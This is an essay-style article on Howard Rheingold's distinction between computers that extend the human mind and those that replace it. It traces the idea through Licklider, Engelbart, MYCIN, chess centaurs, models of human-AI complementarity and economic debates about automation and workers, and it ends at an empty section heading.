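# Howard Rheingold's contrast between augmenting and replacing the human mind, and later debates about AI

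## What Rheingold meant by extending the mind rather than replacing it

In *Tools for Thought* (1985), a history of computing, the American writer Howard Rheingold argues that the personal computer descends from the work of a small number of people who wanted machines to help them think. For most of that history, the computer industry wanted machines that calculate. Rheingold also contrasts the wish for a thinking aid with a goal that many of his contemporaries ascribed to researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), which was to build machines that would do the thinking in people's place. Using a machine to think or work better than one could unaided is usually called augmentation, or intelligence amplification (IA). Replacement means that a machine does a piece of thinking or work in place of the person who did it. Writers on technology have argued over the two ever since, often under the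 label "AI versus IA".

Rheingold describes himself on his website as a writer, artist and teacher, and he lectured for many years at Stanford and Berkeley. He came to computers as a freelance writer with a typewriter, a library card and a telephone. In an interview with the podcaster Ross Dawson, *Howard Rheingold on human cooperation and the origins of technology-enabled mind* (2023), he recalls hearing a rumour that one could write with a keyboard and a screen. He says he then called Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center every Friday until it gave him work. Engineers there were inventing much of the personal computer. An assignment to find interesting people to talk to at the center led him to Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who had been designing computer systems for problem-solving since 1951. Engelbart's 1962 paper changed how Rheingold thought about what he himself could do. MIT Press published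 a revised edition of *Tools for Thought* in 2000, with new interviews with Engelbart and four other people who appear in the book.

Rheingold (1985) sorts his characters into "patriarchs" such as George Boole and John von Neumann, "pioneers" such as Engelbart and J. C. R. Licklider, and younger "infonauts". In the opening chapter, they resist the data-processing orthodoxy, held by nearly everyone in the trade around 1950, that computers were for mathematical calculation and were too fragile and costly for anyone but specialists. AI is barely part of this dispute. Rheingold's alternative is a division of labour in which people and machines each do what they do best, which leaves open how much machines might one day do well.

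### The contrast and the case of Avron Barr

Rheingold contrasts AI with augmentation in chapter 13 of *Tools for Thought*, which is about knowledge engineering, the craft of observing human experts and turning their judgement into rules for a program. He opens by asking whether computers will become tools that extend the power of our minds or evolve into a new intelligent species. Rheingold himself thought the work of the knowledge engineer Avron Barr had the same roots as that of Licklider and of Vannevar Bush, the wartime science administrator who in 1945 proposed a memory-extending machine called the memex. But he wrote that "to many other people" AI looked fundamentally different from augmentation, because its researchers "appear to be more interested in replacing human intelligence than extending it".

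So the plainest statement of the contrast reports what other people thought, and Rheingold disagrees with them alongside it. This shouldn't be given too much weight, because in chapter 7 he writes in his own voice that the founders of AI were "more interested in replacing the scientist than the scientist's file clerk". He seems to have accepted the charge against the founders of the 1950s but doubted it against Barr in the 1980s.

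Barr worked on expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied human specialists' rules to a narrow problem. Such a program had a store of facts about the field, a set of rules for making decisions from them, and a way to explain its recommendations to the user. The builder interviewed a specialist, wrote the specialist's rules of thumb into the program, and asked the specialist to test it. When the program's answer differed from the specialist's, the two people traced it back through the chain of rules to find the fault. They repeated this until the answers matched most of the time. A small-town doctor treating a comatose child could then answer a series of questions from MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing certain infections, and get back a short list of likely organisms.

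Rheingold placed this work in the line of Bush and Licklider because it passed expertise from one human to another through a program. The program also had to explain its reasoning, since a doctor can hardly act on a recommendation without knowing how it was reached. The point, he writes, was "not to outdo the brain but to help human reasoning". Yet Barr also hoped for more than an aid to human reasoning, which is why Rheingold describes his specialty as a bridge between people who saw computers as mind tools and people who saw them as the next step in the evolution of intelligence. Barr thought that the human mind had "known bugs" and that intelligence as it exists in nature need not be the limit of what is possible. He liked to compare AI with aviation, saying that inventors understood flight once they stopped thinking so much about birds, and that machine intelligence might turn out as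 different from ours as a jet is from an eagle.

Rheingold's contrast between extending and replacing the mind covers three separate questions: whether a person with a machine does better than either alone, whose work the machine takes over, and who sets the goals and judges the results. All three arise with CADUCEUS, a diagnostic program at the University of Pittsburgh that Rheingold discusses. Its makers described it as something a physician would use instead of going to the library or consulting a specialist. It therefore extends the physician but replaces the specialist, at least for that consultation, although Rheingold points out that specialists were scarce even in major medical centres, so in many cases there would have been no consultation to replace. Calling the program an extension or a replacement doesn't settle whether physician and program together make better diagnoses, or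 who has the last word on treatment.

### Licklider's partnership

The idea of a partnership came from Licklider, a psychologist of hearing at MIT who later directed money from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, into interactive computing. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took the term "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two dissimilar organisms living together in close union. For example, a single species of insect pollinates the fig tree, and the insect's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so neither can do without the other. Licklider hoped people and computers would form a similar union, each supplying what the other lacks. Until then, computers had only solved problems that somebody had already formulated. He wanted them to help people formulate problems too, and to take part in decisions that had to be made in real time, which was impossible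 while a user might wait a week or more for an answer.

In this partnership, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. Machines would do the routine work that prepares for an insight. Licklider kept a record of his own days and found that this routine work took up most of his thinking time.

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. In the "mechanically extended man", the human supplies all the initiative and direction, and the equipment only lengthens an arm or improves an eye. In a "semi-automatic" system, engineers tried to automate everything, fell short, and left people to do the remaining jobs. Strictly speaking, Licklider did not propose to extend the mind, because an extended man is still only one organism and he wanted two. Rheingold's talk of extending the mind does not distinguish the tool from the partner,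 and the difference came up again when he began to write about chatbots.

Licklider also thought that the partnership would probably end. Programs could already prove theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, and with similar errors. To avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", a phrase that counted him among them, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Until then, he expected a fairly long period in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis, which left fifteen to use it, but added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500". He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years".

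### Engelbart's unit of improvement

Rheingold took a theory of what there is to extend from Engelbart. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purposes, and solve it. The gain might be speed, better understanding, or a solution to a problem that had looked insoluble, but Engelbart was not interested in "isolated clever tricks".

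The thing to improve, on his account, was a whole system of which the brain and the computer are only parts. People rarely grapple with complex problems directly. They use means that their culture has developed, and Engelbart listed four classes of them:

- artefacts, the physical objects with which people handle materials and symbols;
- language, the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols attached to them;
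- methodology, the procedures and strategies by which a person organises the work;
- training, which brings the person's skill with all of these to the point where they are of use.

Engelbart called the combination H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained. Somebody from a society without cars or libraries has the same native abilities as a city-dweller, but cannot drive through traffic or request a book because they lack the necessary language, artefacts, methodology and training.

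Engelbart saw these means as working in a hierarchy. Writing a memorandum, for example, involves planning, developing the subject matter, composing, producing the copy and distributing it, and each of these divides into smaller steps, down to the pencil stroke. Some processes happen entirely within the person, some entirely within the artefact, and others combine the two. His example of an improvement, which Rheingold retells at length, is a writing machine much like the later word processor. At the bottom of the hierarchy, it automates some of the typing. But a writer who can change a draft easily can also take in new ideas as they come and adopt more complex ways of working, so the machine changes the higher levels too. The new methods may then give a use to low-level abilities that previously had none. Rheingold explains that this is why Engelbart called his proposal augmentation when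 the common word was automation.

A machine can replace a person at one task and extend the same person in the larger role that the task serves. Engelbart imagined an architect at a screen whose computer "clerk" draws the hillside site from any angle and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect has given up some drawing and arithmetic and can now examine a building that does not yet exist. Extending and replacing are strict opposites only when both are judged at the same level, either a single task or the person's whole role.

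### How long the partnership was to last

At the end of chapter 13, Rheingold grants that AI researchers might be on a track that would ultimately bypass the technologies that augment human intelligence without surpassing it. He returns to Licklider's suggestion that symbiosis was an intermediate step, for "decades or centuries", before machines outran people's ability to keep up. He allows that the partnership might last only a few human generations and warns that experts consistently underestimate how fast computing changes. Rheingold makes the same qualification more briefly in chapter 1, where he writes that a machine is not going to replace the human mind, "at least not in the foreseeable future". For the immediate future, he considers the question of machine intelligence "less important" than learning to deal with a device that can become whatever people clearly imagine.

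Rheingold's contrast therefore contains both a design recommendation, to build machines that strengthen the person who uses them, and a forecast, that for some decades at least people working with machines will achieve more than machines by themselves. If the forecast fails early, a designer may still want people to set the goals and judge the results, but no longer because the work comes out better. The forecast's time limit comes from Licklider alone. Engelbart's framework sets no such limit, since he expected improvements to continue until every contributing discipline had come to a standstill.

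Licklider's estimate implied that the interim of human-computer partnership would end in 1980, but it had not ended when Rheingold's book appeared five years later. That left Rheingold with Licklider's looser estimate, that the interim might last 10 or 500 years. The boundary between human and computer work had already moved in one area, however. Licklider expected computers to accept "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching. Rheingold quotes that passage in chapter 7, and in chapter 13 he reports a trial in which outside specialists rated MYCIN's recommendations above those of human physicians.

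### What Rheingold has said since

He returned to the subject in *Mind Amplifier*, a sixty-page electronic book that he used as a course text. In the publisher's description, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Howard Rheingold's Mind Amplifier ebook* (2012), Rheingold responds to the question of whether the Web is making us stupid by asking how designing and using digital media mindfully could make us smarter. The danger he contrasts with extending the mind has changed since 1985, from machines replacing the mind to tools dulling it.

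In August 2022, on The Informed Life, a podcast about how people organise information, Rheingold said the problem was that people's know-how lagged behind the power of their tools. Anyone can get a million answers in a second, but the searcher has to decide which are good. A year later he made the point to Dawson in Engelbart's terms, saying that the artefacts had become millions of times more powerful while methodology and training had not advanced comparably. Attention as a learnable skill was again a main theme in *Howard Rheingold on Lucid Life Online*, his 2025 conversation with Michael Garfield.

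Rheingold has made few statements about generative AI, most of them brief. The fullest is in the July 2023 interview with Dawson. He said large language models (LLMs), which produce text from statistical patterns in vast amounts of human writing, could become "the symbiotic thinking partners that Licklider talked about", and that people could train them on their own material. He had asked ChatGPT about the evolution of altruism, a topic close to a seminar he used to teach, and found the answer correct and exhaustive. He was more pessimistic about the public effects, saying that the models strengthen misinformation and targeted propaganda much more than they strengthen people's ability to deal with them. He doubted that engineers could stop the models from producing falsehoods, so he thought people would have to learn to cope with them. He said he lacked the technical knowledge to judge whether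 AI threatens human existence.

By the end of 2024, Rheingold had written in *LLMs* (2024), a post to an online group on peer learning, that he did not find it useful to think of a large language model as an artificial intelligence, and preferred "a tool for thought that requires knowledgeable use". He believed that LLMs do not think or understand but can be useful anyway, and he rejected the view that they are just autocomplete on steroids. Two weeks later he sent the group his essay *AI for IA* (2024), whose title presents AI as a means of augmentation. One member, Roland Legrand, replied that AI was developing into agents that take their own initiatives towards objectives people give them, and that the distinction between tool and agent was becoming hard to maintain. This is close to the distinction Licklider drew in 1960 between the extended man and the partner. In 2025 Rheingold shared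 *Expanded peeragogy starter kit*, a guide to using LLMs in group learning that recommends a shift from "student + AI" to "group + AI". In the posts and the interview, he applies the old idea of extending the mind to LLMs but does not return to the question of how long the partnership will last.

### "AI versus IA" in other hands

Rheingold may not be the source of later uses of the contrast, since Licklider's and Engelbart's papers were also available. Pattie Maes had a doctorate in AI and had worked at MIT's AI laboratory before she moved to its Media Lab. In *Intelligence Augmentation*, Maes (1998) described her previous seven years of work as "IA as opposed to AI". She had given up trying to build a stand-alone machine as intelligent as a human and was building combinations of people and machines.

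In *Two computer scientists, two visions*, a 2024 essay for the consulting firm Roland Berger, the journalist John Markoff gives each side one founder. Engelbart wanted to expand the mind, while John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wanted to build a machine that could replace it. Engelbart's vision took shape first, with the personal computer industry of the 1970s. Markoff writes that McCarthy's is now close to being realised too, citing driverless cars in San Francisco and the Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of general intelligence in a chatbot. Having only two founders makes the story easy to remember, but leaves no obvious place for someone like Barr. Markoff's account follows the same order as Licklider's, with augmentation first and thinking machines afterwards.

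The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, reads Licklider's paper as an argument that augmentation may be a temporary stage before full automation, though one long enough to be worth thinking through. He adds that the signs of rapid progress in AI that Licklider cited did not hold up. Advait Sarkar (2025) of Microsoft Research, in *AI as Tool for Thought*, focuses instead on design and wants AI that makes its users think. He compares software that relieves people of thinking to a cure for exercise that leaves everyone wondering why they are out of breath.

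## When a human and an AI together do better than either alone

Rheingold's main evidence that a program could strengthen human judgement was MYCIN, the Stanford program for diagnosing infections. He claims that outside specialists rated its recommendations above those of human physicians, and that doctors who used it "ended up making accurate diagnoses more often" than before. Only the second claim is about augmentation, because a program can outperform physicians without helping them.

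In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) describe the experiment behind the ratings, which first appeared in the Journal of the American Medical Association. They took ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital and gave the same written summaries to MYCIN and to eight people at Stanford. Rheingold calls all eight physicians, but one was a medical student. Each had to choose drugs before anyone had identified the organism. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged these prescriptions and the treatment the patients had received, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. MYCIN got 52 "acceptable" ratings out of 80, or 65%. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5% and the student got 30%.

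The best faculty member got 50 acceptable ratings and MYCIN got 52, so the program did about as well as a good specialist on these ten cases. The judges also disagreed often. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the developers' book about MYCIN, estimates that two such experts would disagree four times in ten about whether a treatment was acceptable. When a graduate student on the project scored the judges' own recommendations in a similar way, half of the judges scored higher than every prescriber, including MYCIN.

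None of the eight people used MYCIN, so the experiment could not show that doctors did better with it. In two earlier evaluations, the developers had also asked experts to judge the program's own advice. They had meant to test MYCIN on hospital wards, but "this experiment was never undertaken", according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's final chapter. Rheingold gives no figures for his claim about doctors, and the developers' accounts don't support it. Yu and colleagues thought the program could be valuable to physicians with little experience of these diseases, but left open how it would affect patient care.

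### What the team has to beat

People who say that a machine augments a physician may mean only that the physician does better with it than without it. They may also mean that physician and machine together do better than the physician alone and better than the machine alone, which is complementarity. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, write the difference as two formulas, where P(H) is the performance of the human, P(A) that of the AI, and P(H+A) that of the two together:

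- augmentation gain = P(H+A) − P(H)
- synergy, their word for complementarity = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Suppose a physician is right 70% of the time, a program 80%, and the two together 75%. This meets Engelbart's definition of augmentation, which requires only that the person gains, because the physician does five points better with the program than without it. But the team is still five points less accurate than the program alone, so a hospital that cared only about accuracy would let the program decide by itself.

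The team's possible gain depends on how often one member is right when the other is wrong. If the physician is right in 70% of cases and the program in 80%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases. A team that always chose the right answer when either member had it would therefore reach 94%. If the program improves to 98% while the physician stays at 70%, this ceiling rises to 99.4%, but the possible gain over the program alone falls from 14 percentage points to 1.4.

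| In 1,000 cases, with the human right in 700 | AI right in 800 | AI right in 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the human is right | 140 | 14 |
| Only the AI is right | 240 | 294 |
| Both are wrong | 60 | 6 |
| Ceiling for the team | 94% | 99.4% |
| Share of the AI's correct answers the human can wrongly override before the gain is gone | 17.5% | 1.4% |

When the AI is right 98% of the time, the physician will disagree with a correct answer in 294 cases and will alone be right in 14, a ratio of 21 to 1. To improve on the AI, the physician has to accept its answer in nearly all of the 294 cases and override it in the 14. These limits are generous, because they assume that the physician corrects every AI error that he or she could. A physician who corrects half of those errors must override less than 8.75% of the AI's correct answers to improve on an AI that is right 80% of the time, and less than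 0.7% when it is right 98% of the time.

The assumption of independent errors matters as much as the accuracy figures. A physician who fails on every case the AI fails on can't raise the team's accuracy above the AI's, while one who is right on all of those cases raises the ceiling to 100%. Any such ceiling applies only to a team that chooses between two finished answers. When one party's suggestion changes what the other produces, the two can reach an answer that neither had.

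### Overlap and the two thresholds

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when a human and an AI share evidence. It also gives an example of how much the two can gain when they share none. One person in a thousand has a disease, and a physician and a program each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. One alarm raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify treatment, but two independent alarms raise it to 83.1%.

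In the main model, a person estimates an unknown quantity, and the loss is the square of the error. The human and the AI have each seen some of the many independent cues about this quantity, and each reports an average of the cues they have seen. The quality of a report is its precision (the inverse of its variance), which rises with the number of cues. Let h be the precision of the human's evidence, a the precision of the AI's evidence, which defines its capability, and p the precision of what everyone knew beforehand. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. It ranges from 0, when all of the AI's cues are new to the human, to 1, when none are.

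Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse with the AI than without it, or worse than the AI alone. Amin and colleagues instead assume correlation neglect, a mistake often observed in experiments, in which people treat two sources as independent when they rest on the same evidence. For example, a physician who reads a scan and then hears the same opinion from a program that has read the same scan becomes more confident than the evidence allows. The expected loss is 1/(p + h) for the human alone, 1/(p + a) for the AI alone, and 1/T + 2λa/T² for the human with the AI, where T = p + h + a and the λ term is the penalty for overlap.

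Two capability thresholds follow from comparing these losses:

- The augmentation threshold is (p + h)(2λ − 1). Above it, the human does better with the AI than without it. When λ is below ½ the threshold is negative, so even a weak AI helps.
- The automation threshold is [h − 2λp + √((h − 2λp)² + 8λh(p + h))] / 4λ. Above it, the AI alone does better than the human with the AI.

Complementarity exists only while the AI's capability lies between two thresholds. As the overlap λ grows, the thresholds move towards each other until they meet at λ = ½ + h/(2(p + h)). From that point on, no level of AI capability produces complementarity.

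When p and h are both 1, the thresholds meet at an overlap of 0.75. At an overlap of 0.45, the human and AI together do best until the AI's evidence is about 1.55 times as precise as the human's. At 0.67, they do best together only while the AI's precision is between 0.68 and 1.10 times the human's. At 0.85 there is no such range. The human alone does best until the AI's evidence is as precise as the human's, and after that the AI alone does best.

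Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually does better than a person and AI together if AI keeps improving and people's use of it doesn't. Licklider's interim might therefore end even while the person still knows things the machine does not, because the person's input would make the joint result worse than the machine's alone. This conclusion depends on people never learning to discount shared evidence, and on overlap staying constant as AI improves. Amin and colleagues derive the constant overlap by supposing that each new system draws more cues at random from the same accessible pool. New sensors, or physicians who spend their time on information the program cannot access, would change λ.

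### Experiments with all three arms

A test of complementarity compares the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), that human and AI together beat the human alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination beat the human alone by 0.46 when the human was the stronger party, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Tong's *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports that the losses came in tasks that involved judgements and decisions, while teams creating content tended to gain.

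These averages describe older systems. The finding most likely to hold for newer ones is that results depend on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. AI has since become better than people at more kinds of decisions, so losses should be more common where people still have the final word, but some newer experiments don't fit that expectation.

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock decisions with advice from a large language model scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of the two baselines, people without the model and the model on its own. The gain of about 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even without the language model, people had recommendations from a conventional operations-research program, as the model did. The result therefore shows that people and a language model can complement each other when both already have a good tool.

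A human and an AI can do better together even if the person never sees the AI's answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of rating tasks, used the AI's confidence to decide which items to leave to the AI and which to give to people. Dividing the items this way reached 90.3% accuracy, better than either alone. The study also tested AI assistance for the people who rated the remaining items. Once those raters had improved, the form of assistance that had previously worked best made no significant difference. Dividing the items avoids double-counting because nobody has to weigh the AI's opinion against their own, but it works only if something reliably indicates who is more likely to be right.

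Such an indicator can be hard to find. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares people alone, AI alone and combinations of the two on several datasets. On one dataset of 717 items, Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 53.4% of the time and unaided people 46.1%. People with help from Sonnet scored 50.2%, better than unaided people but worse than Sonnet alone. People with another kind of help, from Google's Gemini, scored 44.7%, slightly below unaided people. The best rule for dividing the items between Sonnet and people only equalled Sonnet's score. Choosing correctly between them on every item would have scored 70.4%, so people were right on some items that Sonnet got wrong, but none of the methods used this to beat Sonnet.

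### Forty years of chess

Chess was Rheingold's example of what programs could not yet do. After a quarter century of effort, he wrote, nobody had built an unbeatable program, because the possible continuations multiply too fast for a machine to check them all. A human master rules out all but a few moves at a glance, and Rheingold thought AI designers had never managed to reproduce this ability. He had a good case at the time. In 1985, the year his book came out, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and beat every one. Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that this surprised hardly anyone.

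In 1997 Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue, which couldn't check every continuation but could check enough to beat him. The next year, in León, Spain, he tried a partnership that he called Advanced Chess. He and Veselin Topalov each used a chess program on a computer during play, which guarded them against tactical blunders and let them concentrate on strategy. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. With computers they drew 3–3, and Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculation. The match shows that Topalov gained more from his program than Kasparov did, but because no program played alone, it doesn't show that either man and his program were better than the program by itself.

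A 2005 "freestyle" tournament on Playchess.com came closer to comparing humans, computers and mixed teams, because people and computers could enter in any combination. Humans with machines dominated even the strongest computers, including the chess supercomputer Hydra. Two American amateurs using three computers won, ahead of grandmasters. Kasparov credits their skill at "coaching" the machines to look deeply into the right positions. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that there were eight such tournaments between 2005 and 2008, and that the mixed teams, called centaurs, consistently took first place.

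To find out where this advantage came from, Shoresh and Loewenstein built centaurs entirely from software. They paired Maia, a network that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing against itself. When the two proposed different moves, a "manager" chose between them. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, Maia alone averaged 0.40 against a common opponent, and a Leela of similar strength averaged 0.35. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team reached about 0.50. With a manager that was trained only on game results and had no access to the proposed moves, it reached 0.54. Information about when each partner is reliable apparently helped more than chess knowledge. With an oracle that could simulate both partners and the opponent, the team reached 0.80.

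They then replaced Leela with stronger versions. Both realistic managers still produced a gain when Leela was moderately stronger than Maia, but not when the gap was larger. The oracle produced a gain even then, because the weaker player still had the better move in a small number of important positions, which the realistic managers could not identify.

Human centaurs have had a similar experience as engines improved. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite tournament evidence that ordinary chess ability came to matter less, while skill in choosing, configuring and tuning engines came to matter more. In correspondence chess, where a game can last more than a year and the rules allow engines, humans may now have little left to add. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes a game from before the newest engines. The engines he had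 then favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn ending. Edwards found a different move that led to an ending he could win, but its value lay further ahead than those engines could calculate.

Neural-network engines have since made such discoveries rare. Edwards took his title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. In the fifth championship, long before engines, Hans Berliner had finished with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards thinks a human's main remaining hope is slow manoeuvring in positions with fixed pawns. By 23 August 2026, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all as draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

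The players may still be adding something even when their games are drawn. If neither side makes a losing mistake, a better move earns no extra points, so a human contribution might not show in the score. But this also means that a player can no longer count on turning that contribution into a win, and no engine plays alone in the final for comparison.

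## Whose work is helped and whose is taken over

A correspondence chess player who consults an engine takes nobody's job, but in an office or a laboratory, a machine that helps one person often does work that another person used to do. Rheingold criticised AI's founders for being "more interested in replacing the scientist than the scientist's file clerk", which implies that replacing the clerk would have been unobjectionable. In the same chapter, he describes the machine Licklider wanted as an "electronic file clerk".

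Licklider came to want a partnership between people and computers after studying his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He estimated that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, and no two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed that he often chose problems according to how much clerical work they needed. He had studied only himself, and he wrote that he hoped his case was not typical but feared it was.

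Licklider spent some of those hours teaching an assistant to plot graphs. A computer that plots the graphs augments Licklider but replaces the assistant, at least at plotting. So whether a machine augments or replaces people depends on the person and the task.

The scientist's job isn't necessarily safe either. If a machine did all of Licklider's preparation instantly, the remaining 15% would become his whole job, and he could get through almost seven times as much work. Unless demand for research grew by as much, the machine would replace some scientists too, even though it did only clerical work.

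### What happened to the clerks

Computers took over much clerical work, but some clerks gained from this and others lost. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two groups in the United States whose routine tasks were easy to computerise.

| | Accounting clerks and bookkeepers | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employed in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employed in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
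| Real hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain the difference between accounting and inventory clerks by the tasks that remained. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problems that needed specialised knowledge, so fewer people could do the job and it paid more. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that had required the most training and were left with counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone could do. More people entered the occupation, and pay fell.

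The same pattern held across 303 occupations. Relative to other occupations, wages rose and employment fell where automation removed the less expert tasks, while wages fell and employment rose where it removed the more expert ones. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for a different reason, because more productive clerks met all the demand for their work. Under either explanation, a computer can make the remaining clerks more valuable while reducing their number.

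### Humanly extended machines and reverse centaurs

Licklider had also noticed that some people who worked with computers were hardly being helped. He suggested the name "humanly extended machines" for semi-automatic systems in which people did only the jobs that had not been automated, and wrote that "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped".

The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow describes a similar reversal in his 2026 book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. His 2025 speech *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, based on the book's manuscript, defines a centaur as a person whom a machine assists and a reverse centaur as a person who serves as the machine's body. His main example is an Amazon delivery driver. Cameras in the cab watch the driver's eyes and mouth, and the system reports drivers who miss their quota. The driver is there because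 the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel from the kerb to the porch.

The driver fits Licklider's description, but Licklider's category depends on which tasks are left to the person, while Doctorow's depends on who sets the pace. An operator who does leftover tasks at a comfortable speed is part of a humanly extended machine but is not a reverse centaur. Doctorow likes the system in his own car that warns him when he drifts out of his lane. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, explains that he is a centaur in this case because he can switch the system off whenever he likes.

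An employer can use the same software to help workers or to replace them. Doctorow imagines a hospital that asks its radiologists to look again whenever an AI finds a tumour they missed, even if they then read 98 X-rays a day instead of 100. He also imagines a hospital that dismisses nine in ten of its radiologists and has the rest check the AI's diagnoses at the AI's speed. He expects the second to be more common, because investors are betting on savings in wages. Doctorow also argues that AI cannot do the jobs its sellers promise. His worry about radiologists' jobs doesn't depend on this, since a hospital with a better AI would have even more reason to dismiss them.

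### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson gave the contrast between augmentation and replacement its best-known economic form. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that the field has aimed too much at imitating people, a goal he traces to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine's answers could pass for a human's. His argument has five main steps:

1. A machine that imitates a human ability can substitute for the people who have it, and employers who have access to such machines will often make the substitution.
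2. Bargaining power comes from controlling something that others need. A worker's knowledge gives the worker power while it stays in the worker's head, but once someone has codified it, a company can own and copy it.
3. People whom machines can replace therefore lose income and influence. A government could still share out the wealth, but the recipients would be in a weak position if those who controlled the machines decided to stop.
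4. A machine that lets people do things they could never do before makes them more valuable. They remain indispensable and can insist on a share of what they help to produce.
5. Researchers, executives and lawmakers nevertheless have too much incentive to automate. In the United States in 2021, for example, the top federal tax rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains.

In what Brynjolfsson calls the "Turing Trap", people without power have no way to improve their position. He wants to remove the extra incentives for automation and replace the Turing test with benchmarks for systems that achieve more than humans could alone. He doesn't want to slow AI down.

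Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more value. If Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots but no modern medicine. To support the fourth step, he points out that median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820, and that jet engines made each pilot far more productive while the number of pilots grew. But the number grew because demand for flights rose even faster than productivity. He grants that most technologies both augment and replace, and that much depends on how people use them.

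*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) objects that the distinction hides the people who lose. A nineteenth-century knitting frame arguably augmented its operator, but it also took away the livelihoods of several other textile workers. Brynjolfsson's bulldozer example has the same problem. An employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, but needs fewer workers to dig the same hole. The fourth step therefore holds for the people who keep using the machine, but it holds for the whole workforce only if demand grows enough.

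### When help makes a skill less scarce

A machine can also weaken the bargaining position of experts by helping beginners. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) gives the example of London taxi drivers, most of whom spent three or four years memorising the city's streets. Digital maps now give anyone with a phone the same ability. Taxi drivers' wages have fallen, but millions of people who could already drive can now do similar work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone.

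Agrawal and colleagues regard this as a hopeful case, and their model shows when it could be. A product requires two tasks, and only some workers have the skill for the first. Suppose one worker in three has it and earns 0.50 an hour, while the others earn 0.30 elsewhere. An AI then takes over the skilled task at a cost of 0.40 per unit of output, and splitting the work between human and AI loses 30% of output. An hour of human work on the second task is now worth 0.7 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.42, whoever does it. Of every three workers, two gain 0.12 an hour and one loses 0.08, so total pay rises and inequality falls. If every worker already had the skill, the same AI would only lower pay.

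This is a serious problem for the Turing Trap argument, because the map both automates navigation and augments the new driver. Brynjolfsson's second step is that workers have power when they control scarce knowledge. The new drivers have work because the knowledge is no longer scarce, so augmentation gives them a job without the bargaining power he expects in his fourth step.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, quote Licklider's hope for a partnership and ask which kinds would help workers. They imagine an assistant for aircraft mechanics that suggests tests, completes paperwork and helps trainees become experts sooner. Novices would gain, but experienced mechanics might face more competition for the difficult repairs. Acemoglu and colleagues call such tools "expertise-leveling" and consider their effect on workers ambiguous. They say the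 same of tools that only make people faster at what they already do, since greater output can lower prices and wages. Of their five types of technology, only the one that creates new tasks for human experts is clearly good for workers.

On this view, augmentation in Engelbart's sense may or may not raise a person's pay. Gans, a co-author of *The Turing Transformation*, replied that he still didn't know what "pro-worker AI" meant. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that people should judge a technology by its effect on society as a whole, not on particular workers. But even if society gains, the assistant could still help or harm a particular mechanic.

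### Call centres, payrolls and chat logs

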